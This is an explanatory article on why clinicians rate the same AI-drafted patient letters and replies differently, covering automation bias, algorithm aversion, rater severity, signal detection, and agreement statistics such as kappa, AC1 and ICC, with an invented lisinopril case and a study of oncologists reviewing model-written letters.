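# Automation bias and tolerance for AI-written text: why clinicians rate the same drafts differently

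## What reviewing an AI draft involves and why two reviewers can differ

Some hospitals and clinics use language models, programs that generate text in response to a prompt, to draft documents that a clinician would otherwise write alone, such as replies to patients' messages, summaries of hospital stays, and letters explaining test results. A clinician checks the draft against the medical record, edits it, and then sends or files it. Clinicians who review the same draft often disagree about how good it is. Part of the disagreement comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it carefully enough to catch errors. Part comes from tolerance for machine-written text, which is how much machine-like style or imperfection a reviewer accepts before marking a draft down or rejecting it. Reviewers also differ in strictness and clinical opinion, and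 a single score combines all of these factors.

### The task, and what researchers ask about it

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patient messages in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. In the setup they describe, the draft appears below the patient's message, and the clinician either edits it or ignores it and writes a reply from scratch. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. The live pilots ran mostly in the message inbox of Epic, a widely used medical record system, and clinicians had to edit nearly all drafts before sending them. Most of the 35 studies, though, used simulated messages or real ones with the patients' identities removed.

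The review setting affects what a rating means. In a live inbox, the reviewer may know the patient, has other messages waiting, and is responsible for the reply. In a simulated study, the reviewer knows only what the researchers supply, and no patient reads the reply.

Some faults are also harder to check for than others. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes the usual failures of AI scribes, tools that draft clinical notes: they leave content out, attribute statements wrongly, and add subtle inventions. A reviewer can compare an invented detail with the record, but to notice an omission, they have to know or find out what the draft should have contained.

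Studies differ a good deal in what reviewers report. The most concrete task is marking errors, which seven medical oncologists did for 50 model-written protocols in Pakull et al (2026). An error counted as critical if it could harm the patient. The oncologists also estimated the editing effort and gave a net promoter score, a market research measure based on how likely someone is, from 0 to 10, to recommend a product. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages for correctness, completeness, empathy and editing effort. Senior physicians in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared summaries for completeness, conciseness, cohesion and freedom from confabulation (invented content). In some of the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, reviewers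 reported much less, such as a thumbs up or down, or a choice between sending, editing and rejecting.

These questions measure different things. The number of errors a reviewer reports depends on whether they looked for any. An estimate of editing effort covers style as well as fact, and rewriting a stiff paragraph takes longer than correcting a date. Willingness to recommend mostly reflects the clinician's opinion of the tool, which can be favorable even if the last draft was poor.

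### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

The study of automation bias grew out of flight research in the 1990s. Aviation had automated many cockpit tasks to reduce human error. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, Skitka argued that the automated aids could also produce a new kind of error, which takes two forms. People make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction without verifying it or despite contradictory information, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it.

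In one experiment in the report, 80 undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft and responded to events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, so participants could make omission errors by missing them. At other times it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, so participants could also err by following it. People with the aid missed more of the unprompted events than people without it.

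They did this even though they underestimated the aid. It gave notice of 94% of events, but participants put the figure at about 81% on average. A person can therefore rely on a system too much and still underrate it when asked, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask clinicians whether they trust their drafting tool. The participants also differed widely. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, while one person followed none.

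The idea then entered medicine through clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts or advice. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) adopt an earlier definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They cite earlier studies of computer-aided mammogram reading, computerized interpretation of heart tracings, and general practitioners' choice of drugs. Their own study used a simulated prescribing system, where an omission error meant prescribing a harmful drug when no alert had appeared, and a commission error meant withholding a safe drug because of a false alert.

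Both errors take a different form with a draft than with an alert, because the software produces the document itself instead of a comment on the clinician's decision. The reviewer makes a commission error by leaving a wrong sentence in, and an omission error by failing to add something the draft lacks. Nothing prompts the reviewer to check the wrong sentence, because it looks like all the others. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also notes that older instruments, such as laboratory analyzers, supply data for the clinician to interpret, whereas AI systems supply an interpretation, which enters the clinician's thinking directly.

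Too little checking also has more than one cause. One is that the reviewer never opens the record. But Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Skitka considered a third possibility, that people notice the contradicting information but discount it in favour of the machine's. All three reviewers would approve the same faulty draft. A reminder to open the record might help the first reviewer but would do little for the other two.

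### Discounting what a machine wrote

The opposite tendency is to discount output because a machine produced it. The best-known version is algorithm aversion, a term Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) use in *Algorithm Aversion* for people's habit of choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical one. In several of their five studies, participants predicted how well business students had done, then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. The researchers' explanation is that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

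It is unclear how far this carries over to drafts. The participants were students and online workers who forecast outcomes and could later see the right answers, whereas a clinician who approves a reply may never learn how it turned out. The participants also had to accept one set of forecasts unchanged, while a reviewer can edit a draft. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly, so an editable draft might provoke less aversion than a fixed one.

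A low rating of an AI draft shows aversion to AI only if the reviewer would have rated the same text higher if a colleague had written it. A reviewer who marks down a vague sentence might mark it down in a colleague's draft too, and a single rating of one draft is not enough to tell.

Reviewers with calibrated trust rely on a system more when it is right and less when it is wrong, so they avoid both accepting too much and rejecting too much. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Workload and lack of time can keep people's reliance from matching their trust. They define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. Their example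 of distrust is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley had earlier called such overreliance misuse and such rejection disuse, and remarked that large individual differences make it hard to predict who will use automation and when.

Lee and See note that people can trust a system as much as its average performance warrants and still fail to distinguish its good output from its bad, which they call poor resolution. For example, a reviewer might know that one draft in ten contains a serious fault and therefore skim every draft equally briefly. The faulty drafts then go out even though the reviewer's general opinion of the tool is accurate.

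### One draft and four reviewers

In an invented case, a woman of 61 who started lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, three weeks ago writes to her clinic that she has a dry cough and asks whether she should stop the tablets. The AI draft opens with thanks and sympathy, explains over three paragraphs that a dry cough is a common side effect, and advises her to keep taking the tablets and raise the cough at her appointment in four weeks. It wrongly states that she has been on lisinopril for three months. It also doesn't mention a blood test. Patients who start this drug usually need one within a couple of weeks to check their kidneys and potassium, and her record contains no such test. Four clinicians score the draft from 1 to 5.

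Dr Ahmed reads the draft between two appointments, finds it sensible and gives it a 5 without opening the record. In doing so, Dr Ahmed accepts the wrong duration, which is a commission error, and overlooks the missing test, which is an omission error.

Dr Brandt opens the record and sees both faults. She decides that the duration does not matter, since the patient knows when she started the tablets and the advice would be the same. She asks a nurse to arrange the blood test and sees no need to mention it in the reply. She also gives the draft a 5. Another clinician might call that too generous, but her score is not due to inattention.

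Dr Costa thinks the reply sounds like a leaflet, gives it a 3 and rewrites most of it from memory, including the wrong duration. Real doctors in *Editing with AI* (2025) also found model-written answers too long and too formal. One said an answer needed only minimal changes but still altered it to sound more natural. Length can be measured, and Guo and colleagues report that drafts generally run longer than clinicians' own replies, but how many points a long reply should lose is a matter of taste.

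Dr Duval would switch the patient now to a related drug that seldom causes a cough rather than leave her coughing for another four weeks, so he gives the draft a 2 and reads no further. This is a difference of clinical opinion, and his preference alone does not make the draft's advice an error. One doctor in *Editing with AI* similarly described changes to timelines as "specific to each doctor". Specialty may matter too. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* suggests that differing perspectives among specialties explain some of the disagreement about a model's treatment recommendations. It can only suggest this because its survey was anonymous and incomplete and did not allow formal statistics on agreement.

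A high score can therefore mean a good draft, a tolerant reviewer or an inattentive one. Low scores are equally hard to interpret, because the two clinicians who marked the draft down had noticed neither of its two faults. Only Dr Brandt found them, and she gave top marks. The amount of editing is also misleading, since Dr Costa changed the most text but corrected no errors. Asking reviewers to list errors could have distinguished Dr Brandt from Dr Ahmed, but understanding Dr Duval would still require asking for reasons.

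### Reviewers, shared bias and the model

The reviewers' four scores could differ for several reasons. Dr Costa may score lower than his colleagues on almost every draft, a stable tendency called severity, whose opposite is leniency. Dr Duval may rate other drafts generously and object only to the advice in this one, which would make his 2 a case-specific difference. Dr Ahmed might give the same draft a 3 on a quieter day. That would be occasion variation, a change between two ratings of the same draft by the same person. One score from each clinician is not enough to tell which of these explains the differences.

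Shared reviewer bias is an error of judgement that most reviewers have in common. If twenty clinicians as hurried as Dr Ahmed had reviewed the draft, they would all have given it a 5, and it would still have lacked the blood test. A larger panel helps when individual errors cancel out, but it doesn't correct an error they share. The bias can also lower scores, as when a whole panel marks down a sound draft because a machine wrote it.

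A systematic model error is a fault that the model repeats for an identifiable reason. For example, the clinic's software might give the model the patient's message and medication list but no laboratory results, so that its replies to patients who have just started lisinopril repeatedly leave out the reminder about the blood test. The omission is in the drafts whether the reviewer notices it, as Dr Brandt did, or misses it, as Dr Ahmed did. To show that an error is systematic, someone has to compare many similar drafts with the records and, ideally, give the model the missing results to see whether the fault disappears. The wrong duration might be a chance slip that never recurs.

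Style is harder to classify as an error. A model that answers every short question in three paragraphs has a systematic trait, but whether that trait is an error depends on what patients need, even if everyone on a review panel dislikes long replies.

Reviewers can also share a bias that hides a systematic model error. If the model always leaves out the blood test and no reviewer looks for one, the reviewers will agree on high scores and the ratings will not reveal the omission.

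## Separating the draft, the reviewer and chance in a rating

The four clinicians gave the same reply to a coughing patient a 5, a 5, a 3 and a 2. If the same people rate more drafts, a researcher can split each score into parts and estimate how large each part usually is. The usual method is generalizability theory, which researchers in medical education use to study exam marks. As Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, explain, it divides the variance of the scores (their spread, in squared points) into components, one for each source of variation. With drafts and reviewers as the sources, a single score breaks down like this:

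rating = overall mean + draft quality + reviewer severity + case-specific difference + occasion variation

The overall mean is the average score over all drafts and reviewers. Draft quality is how far above or below that mean a draft's average score would be if every potential reviewer rated it. The severity term is negative for a strict reviewer and positive for a lenient one. The case-specific difference is the remaining part of the score that would stay the same if the reviewer rated the same draft again, and occasion variation is the part that would change.

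Suppose the four clinicians have all rated the same 50 drafts, and their ratings average 3.5 overall. The cough draft averages 3.75, so its quality term is +0.25.

| Reviewer | Average over 50 drafts | Severity term | Expected score for the cough draft | Actual score | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Ahmed | 4.0 | +0.5 | 4.25 | 5 | +0.75 |
| Dr Brandt | 3.5 | 0 | 3.75 | 5 | +1.25 |
| Dr Costa | 2.5 | −1.0 | 2.75 | 3 | +0.25 |
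| Dr Duval | 4.0 | +0.5 | 4.25 | 2 | −2.25 |

Dr Costa's 3 is slightly higher than he would usually give a draft that his colleagues like this much, though it looks harsh beside two 5s. Dr Duval is normally generous, so his 2 is well below what we would expect from his record.

The remainder still mixes the case-specific difference with occasion variation. To separate them, Dr Duval would have to rate the draft again after he had forgotten his first score. A second 2 would point to a lasting objection to the advice, and a 4 would suggest that he was having a bad day the first time. A study with one rating per reviewer and draft cannot make this distinction, however many drafts it includes. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which uses language models as raters, has the same limitation. It has only one observation for each combination of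 conditions, so its most detailed interaction cannot be separated from leftover error.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in professional judgment "noise", and they have other names for these parts. Level noise is variation in the average level of different people's judgments, which is severity. Pattern noise is variation in how particular people respond to particular cases. Its stable part corresponds to the case-specific difference, and its passing part, called occasion noise, corresponds to occasion variation. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) used these definitions to review 14 medical studies in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*.

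Dlugos and colleagues also equate level noise with disagreement between raters, and pattern noise with one rater's inconsistency over time. This is misleading for drafts, because stable pattern noise is also disagreement between raters. If Dr Duval objected to the advice every time he rated the draft, he would be consistent but would still disagree with his colleagues.

In one study in their review, Rutkow and colleagues asked surgeons about the same 19 cases on separate occasions. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed. Some surgeons may have had good reasons to change their minds, so the changes may not all be noise. The surgeons also disagreed with one another, and more than 90% of them gave the same answer in only five cases.

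A case-specific difference is not always a mistake, either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that rating criteria often allow several valid interpretations, so more than one score for the same item can be reasonable. The variance model treats Dr Duval's 2 the same way whether it is correct, mistaken or one of several reasonable scores.

Published variance figures also depend on which terms the researchers estimated. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) treat the physician's 2.4% share of the variance as level noise and the 81.8% residual as pattern and occasion noise. But they fitted no term for the individual case, so the residual also includes real differences between cases.

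### Strict and lenient examiners

Medical researchers have studied rater severity mostly in exams, where strict examiners are known as hawks and lenient ones as doves. A 1974 analysis identified one hawk, "Examiner X", in the exam for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. Of the 367 candidates X examined, 46.3% passed, compared with 66.0% of the other candidates.

McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, studied a later version of the clinical part of that exam on a much larger scale, using 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates. At each of seven tasks, called stations, two examiners watched the same encounter and independently marked it on a four-point scale from clear fail to clear pass. If one examiner tended to give lower marks than the other, the candidate's performance could not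 be the reason, because both had seen the same one. This resembles two clinicians rating the same draft.

A simple comparison of examiners' averages would be unfair, because some examiners see weaker candidates or harder stations. McManus and colleagues therefore used a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates all of these influences together:

log-odds of a given mark = candidate's ability − station's difficulty − difficulty of reaching that mark − examiner's severity

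The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of getting the mark divided by the chance of not getting it. The model places examiners on a common scale through chains of shared work. If A has examined with B, and B with C, the model can compare A with C, but it cannot compare groups of examiners with no link between them. When the researchers used only two consecutive sittings of the exam, the data split into 19 unconnected groups.

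With all nine sittings linked, the standard deviation was 0.87 for candidates' ability, 0.33 for examiners' severity and 0.10 for stations' difficulty. Candidates accounted for 87% of the variance, examiners for 12% and stations for 1%. Most examiners were somewhere in the middle rather than divided into hawks and doves. Adjusting the marks for severity would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates.

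That effect is small partly because ten examiners assessed each candidate. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, a follow-up study, notes that this diluted the influence of any one severe examiner. A draft in a clinician's inbox may have only one reviewer, whose severity would then affect the rating in full.

Severity was also fairly stable. McManus and colleagues estimated it separately in two periods for 749 examiners, and the two estimates correlated at 0.46. The correlation was 0.60 among examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, but only 0.13 among the 47 who had seen the fewest. After 50 candidates, the standard error of an examiner's estimated severity was still 0.19, more than half the standard deviation among examiners. A dozen drafts are therefore probably too few to show that a clinician is strict.

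The 12% figure is a share of the main effects only, because the model had no term for an examiner's reaction to a particular candidate or station. *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, a study of supervisors' ratings of ear, nose and throat trainees, did estimate how supervisors reacted to particular trainees. These reactions accounted for 10.4% of the variance, almost as much as the supervisors' overall severity (10.8%). Differences between trainees accounted for 26.9%, and variation between encounters and unexplained error together accounted for 40.1%.

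Examiners' severity can also matter far more than it did in the physicians' exam. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a 2008 communication skills exam in which examiners' severity accounted for 44% of the variability in scores and students' ability for only 10.3%. Because a reply to a patient is also communication, the lower severity figure from the physicians' exam may not be the better guide, but neither exam involved written drafts.

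*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied a many-facet Rasch model to 15 raters' scores of news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. Adjusting for the raters' severity and use of the scale moved two language models trained on human feedback ahead of all the other models and the human-written summaries. Unusually harsh raters had scored one of the two.

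The new ranking is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers could not estimate a joint model, so they fit each source separately, and separate fits do not automatically share a scale. They describe the work as a proof of concept. Their raters' severity also varied between sources, but the usual adjustment assumes it stays the same. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls that assumption potentially unrealistic and also questions whether severity is unaffected by the order in which raters see the material, as is usually assumed.

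### Where the model's errors go

A model's mistake can affect any of several terms, or none, depending on who notices it, so none of the five terms is called "model error".

If every reviewer notices that a draft omits the blood test and takes off 2 points, the draft's quality term falls by 2. If nobody notices, the ratings don't change. If half of a large panel notices, the draft's average falls by 1. Ratings from the reviewers who caught the omission are 1 point below that average, and the others' ratings are 1 point above it. An analyst would record this as a case-specific difference between reviewers, although the cause is a fault in the text.

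A systematic model error can look like reviewer severity. Suppose the model omits the blood test from every draft in the study, and only Dr Brandt checks for it and deducts points. Her scores will be lower than her colleagues' on every draft, just as a severe reviewer's would be. A statistical adjustment for severity would then raise her scores to match the others and remove the only sign of the error. Researchers should therefore find out what low-scoring reviewers objected to before adjusting anyone's scores.

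The draft quality term includes any bias that reviewers share, because it is the rating they would give the draft on average. Tavakol and Brennan call the equivalent average for a student the universe score. If reviewers all like long replies, a long reply has higher "quality" even if patients find it harder to read.

### One panel for both models or one each

Suppose a hospital compares two equally good models. Two reviewers rate model P's drafts from 0 to 20, and two other reviewers rate model Q's. Reviewers' severity has a standard deviation of 2 points, so its variance is 4. The average severity of two reviewers has a variance of 4 ÷ 2 = 2. When the hospital subtracts one panel's mean from the other's, the two variances add up to 4, so severity alone gives the difference a standard deviation of 2 points. If severity follows a bell curve, one model will appear to be more than 2 points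 better about a third of the time. Rating more drafts does not reduce this error, because each reviewer brings the same severity to every draft.

In a crossed design, the same two reviewers rate drafts from both models. Each reviewer's severity is then part of both models' mean ratings, so it cancels when the hospital subtracts one from the other.

Now suppose that clinicians in general give longer replies an extra point, and that model P writes longer replies than model Q. Model P gains a point under both designs, and recruiting more reviewers does not remove it.

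| Reviewers per panel | Standard deviation due to severity, separate panels | Standard deviation due to severity, one crossed panel | Advantage to P from shared bias, either design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 points | 0 | 1 point |
| 8 | 1 point | 0 | 1 point |
| 32 | 0.5 points | 0 | 1 point |

A bias that raised both models' scores equally would not affect the comparison between them, but it would matter if the hospital wanted to know whether either model was good enough to use. Tavakol and Brennan distinguish relative error, which affects rankings, from absolute error, which affects the scores themselves. In a crossed design, reviewer severity contributes only to absolute error. Two strict reviewers can therefore rank the models correctly but score both below the hospital's minimum.

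Crossing also doesn't remove a reviewer's liking for a particular model. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found how much this can matter when they rechecked their own benchmark. Eight language models had chosen emojis to express the emotion in 290 sentences, and three Bangla speakers had rated every model on every sentence from 1 to 5. The raters' averages ranged from 2.86 to 4.35, but those differences cancelled out when the researchers compared models, because all three had rated everything.

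The raters still disagreed about which models were better. Claude 3 Haiku came third overall, but first without one rater and last without another. A conventional test showed significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat instead treated the three raters as a sample of all possible raters, they found none.

The raters disagreed partly because they responded differently to length. One gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, while another showed no clear preference for more. Clinicians who differ in their tolerance for long replies would disagree about a wordy model in the same way.

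More sentences would not have solved the problem, because a rater who likes a model's style likes it in every sentence. The researchers calculate that a reliable ranking from these 290 sentences would take 27 raters. Even that looks optimistic, because the raters disagreed about the models by more than the models' averages differed, which leaves no clear quality difference to rank. Clinicians probably agree more about medical replies than these raters did about emojis, so the figure of 27 does not apply to them, but the reason for adding reviewers instead of drafts still does.

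Ignoring the raters' habits also makes results look more certain than they are. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that p-values were far too small when the analysis ignored how each rater behaved across items. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.

### Ability and threshold

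A reviewer who flags few drafts might notice most of the faults but let the minor ones pass, or might miss the faults altogether. Signal detection theory, a psychological account of how people tell signals from background noise, separates these two possibilities.

It assumes that every draft arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty drafts arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some sound drafts look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The reviewer flags a draft when suspicion passes a certain threshold. Ability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty drafts and for sound ones, in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is zero when it lies halfway between the two averages and positive when the reviewer needs more suspicion than that before flagging anything. Researchers calculate both from how often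 the reviewer flags each kind of draft:

d′ = z(share of faulty drafts flagged) − z(share of sound drafts flagged)

c = −½ × [z(share of faulty drafts flagged) + z(share of sound drafts flagged)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The table shows the measures for three invented reviewers. The last column is calculated as if each had read 100 drafts, 20 of them faulty.

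| Reviewer | Faulty drafts flagged | Sound drafts flagged | d′ | c | Drafts flagged out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 32 (16 faulty, 16 sound) |
| B | 50% | 4.6% | 1.68 | 0.84 | about 14 (10 faulty, 4 sound) |
| C | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 26 (10 faulty, 16 sound) |

A and B are equally good at telling faulty drafts from sound ones. B misses more faults only because B needs stronger grounds to flag a draft, and B could match A's results exactly by lowering that threshold. C catches the same share of faults as B but flags four times as many sound drafts. If C lowered the threshold to catch more faults, C would raise even more false alarms.

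Dr Brandt had seen both faults in the cough draft, so her rating of 5 reflected her threshold. Dr Ahmed had not opened the record, so a lower threshold would not have helped. A reviewer's tolerance for machine-written text mainly affects the threshold, while automation bias can affect either the threshold or the ability to detect faults. It reduces detection when reviewers stop checking, and it raises the threshold when they see a contradiction but give the machine the benefit of the doubt.

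The calculation requires knowing which drafts are faulty. In an ordinary rating study nobody has established this independently, so researchers see only that B flagged 14 drafts and C flagged 26, which might make C look more careful. If B lowered the threshold until B also flagged 26 drafts, about 15 of them would be faulty, compared with only 10 of C's. Researchers who only count flags therefore cannot tell whether a reviewer discriminates as well as B or as poorly as C.

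The number of flags is also a poor guide to the model's error rate. In this example, 20% of the drafts are faulty, but A flags 32% of them all, B 14% and C 26%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* addresses the same problem in language models used as judges. Its correction uses the judge's rates of correct and false detection, which researchers have to estimate from cases that people have already labeled.

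If several reviewers rate the same drafts, a statistical model can partly make up for the lack of known errors. It uses the reviewers' pattern of agreement to estimate which drafts are probably faulty and how often each reviewer catches faults or raises false alarms. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the best-known model of this type, by Dawid and Skene, to allow for some items being harder to judge than others. With enough overlapping reviews, such a model might distinguish B from C. But its estimates reflect the reviewers' consensus, so if nobody on the panel looks for the missing blood test, the model will classify the draft as sound and treat any outsider who flags the omission as raising a false alarm.

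### What agreement coefficients hide

Studies often summarize disagreement in a single coefficient, and which one they choose can change the conclusion. Suppose two reviewers check 100 paragraphs for errors. Both flag one paragraph, each flags two more that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 95. They agree on 96 paragraphs, so raw agreement is 96%.

Most of that agreement comes from paragraphs that neither reviewer flagged. Two people who each flagged three paragraphs at random would agree about 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both try to correct for such chance agreement with the same formula:

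coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa and AC1 differ in how they define chance agreement. Kappa uses the probability that the two reviewers would agree if each flagged paragraphs at random at their own usual rate: 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.942, which gives a kappa of 0.31. AC1 uses twice the product of the average share of paragraphs flagged and the share not flagged: 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.058, which gives an AC1 of 0.96. By common rules of thumb, the kappa indicates fair agreement and the AC1 almost perfect agreement, although both come from the same ratings.

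The table keeps each reviewer at three flags and changes only how many they share.

| Paragraphs both reviewers flag | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 96% | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

AC1 is still 0.94 when the reviewers share no flags, so a high AC1 is possible even when they completely disagree about where the errors are. Kappa reflects that disagreement but not how little evidence there is, since one more paragraph flagged by both reviewers raises it from 0.31 to 0.66. It also doesn't show that the reviewers agreed about 95 paragraphs.

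Errors are usually the rarer category in this kind of work (the oncologists in the study by Pakull and colleagues found them in 230 of 1,420 paragraphs), so the choice between kappa and AC1 matters. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) prefers AC1 because a few mistakes can drive kappa close to zero when one category is much more common than the other. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was exactly 0 in some sets of ratings where one of the two annotators always chose the same category, although raw agreement and AC1 were high. The researchers regard kappa as misleading here and conclude that the annotators agreed strongly. But an annotator who always gives the same answer has not shown that they can tell the categories apart, and a kappa of zero correctly reflects that.

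These coefficients also don't show the direction of a disagreement. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, point out that accuracy and kappa stay the same if the counts of missed faults and false alarms are swapped. For example, one reviewer checks 100 paragraphs, ten of them faulty, and finds five of the ten with no false alarms. Another checks 100 paragraphs, five of them faulty, and finds all five but also flags five sound ones. Both reviewers score a kappa of 0.64 against the correct answers, though only the first would let faulty text through to patients. Rao and Callison-Burch advise researchers to publish the full table of counts, or at least separate figures for missed faults and false alarms.

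For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between drafts. The ICC for absolute agreement counts differences in reviewers' severity as disagreement, while the ICC for consistency ignores them. Suppose one reviewer gives three drafts a 3, a 4 and a 5, and another gives them a 1, a 2 and a 3. They rank the drafts identically, but the second reviewer scores each one two points lower. The ICC for consistency is 1.00, as is an ordinary correlation, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.33. If a study doesn't name the version it used, readers can't tell whether its ICC counts severity.

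The ICC also depends on how much the drafts differ in quality. Suppose the case-specific and occasion parts together have a variance of 0.5. If the drafts' quality has a variance of 2, the ICC for consistency is 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.80. If a better model produces drafts of more even quality, with a variance of 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33, even though the reviewers are just as careful.

Neither kappa nor the ICC measures how much a reviewer's scores change from one day to the next. *Clinical assessment of transthoracic echocardiography skills* gives this as a reason to use generalizability theory, which can estimate the effects of raters, cases and occasions together. Even this method doesn't solve the problem of bias that all the reviewers share. If they all prefer long replies, their preference counts as a real difference between drafts and can raise the ICC.

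## Studies in which several clinicians rate the same drafts

At Essen University Hospital in Germany, groups of specialists called molecular tumor boards use genetic findings from patients' tumors to recommend treatment for advanced cancer. They record their advice in technical protocols that few patients can follow. Pakull and colleagues had a language model turn such protocols into letters in plain German, and two oncologists reviewed each letter. The researchers traced a fault in the model to its cause. Reviewers also differed widely in whether they would recommend the letters, but the evidence about why is much weaker.

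### Seven oncologists and 50 letters

The letters covered 25 cases, and the board had recommended a treatment in 20 of them. The researchers favored treatment cases because those letters are more complex, so more can go wrong in them.

The model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had scored best of eight models on automatic measures, wrote two letters for each case. For one, it received instructions and the board's protocol. For the other, it also received an expert-written example of each section as a guide to the hospital's usual tone and level of detail. Nobody corrected the letters before the review.

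Seven specialists in oncology or hematology supplied 100 ratings, about 14 each. The researchers did not tell them which prompt had produced a letter, and no reviewer saw both letters for the same case. The reviewers knew that a model had written the letters, because one question mentioned "the AI-generated draft shown above". They had all attended a training session and practiced on five other protocols. The board's protocol appeared on screen beside the letter, so checking a statement took less effort than searching a medical record.

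The reviewers first marked errors paragraph by paragraph. An error could be a wrong fact, an omission, unnecessary content or poor language. It was minor if it posed no risk, major if it could mislead the patient but was unlikely to cause harm, and critical if it could lead to harm. Explanations that went beyond the board's protocol did not count as errors in themselves, since a patient may need them.

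The reviewers then estimated how much editing the letter needed before a patient could read it, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Finally, they scored from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the draft. Scores of 9 and 10 count as favorable, 7 and 8 as neutral, and 0 to 6 as unfavorable. The cutoff between 6 and 7 can exaggerate small differences between reviewers, since one who gives every letter a 6 counts as wholly unfavorable and one who gives every letter a 7 counts as wholly neutral.

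| | Instructions only | Instructions and example |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked, both reviewers combined | 108 | 145 |
| Most common type of error | Language (40) | Factual (69) |
| Letters with a critical error | 5 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Median editing effort (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Median recommendation score (0 to 10) | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Unfavorable recommendation scores | 20 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

### The split over recommending the letters

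The reviewers expected low or very low editing effort in 52 of the 100 ratings. They were less willing to recommend the letters, giving 46 unfavorable scores and 29 favorable ones. Unfavorable scores ranged from 2 of 14 letters for one reviewer to 12 of 14 for another, and the reviewers' median scores ranged from 4 to 10.

Two reviewers gave 24 of the 46 unfavorable scores. If each reviewer rated about 14 letters, about 30% of the other five reviewers' scores were unfavorable. Without those two, favorable scores would have outnumbered unfavorable ones, so the overall verdict on the letters depended on who was on the panel.

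At least three quarters of the most generous reviewer's scores were 10s, but this reviewer must also have given some letters an unfavorable score (6 or less), because every reviewer's unfavorable share was at least 14%. This reviewer seems to have accepted most drafts readily and turned down a few.

The six-point gap between reviewers' medians is far larger than the difference between the prompts. Within a case, the letter written with the example typically scored one point lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 points lower to half a point higher. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the reviewer effect, because the six-point gap is between the two most extreme of seven reviewers, while the one-point figure is a typical difference over 25 cases. The one-point figure may also partly reflect differences in reviewers' severity, because different people rated the two letters for each case.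 In a crossed design, the same reviewers would have rated both letters, and their severity would have cancelled within the case. Here it would cancel over the whole set only if each reviewer had rated a similar mix of letters from both prompts.

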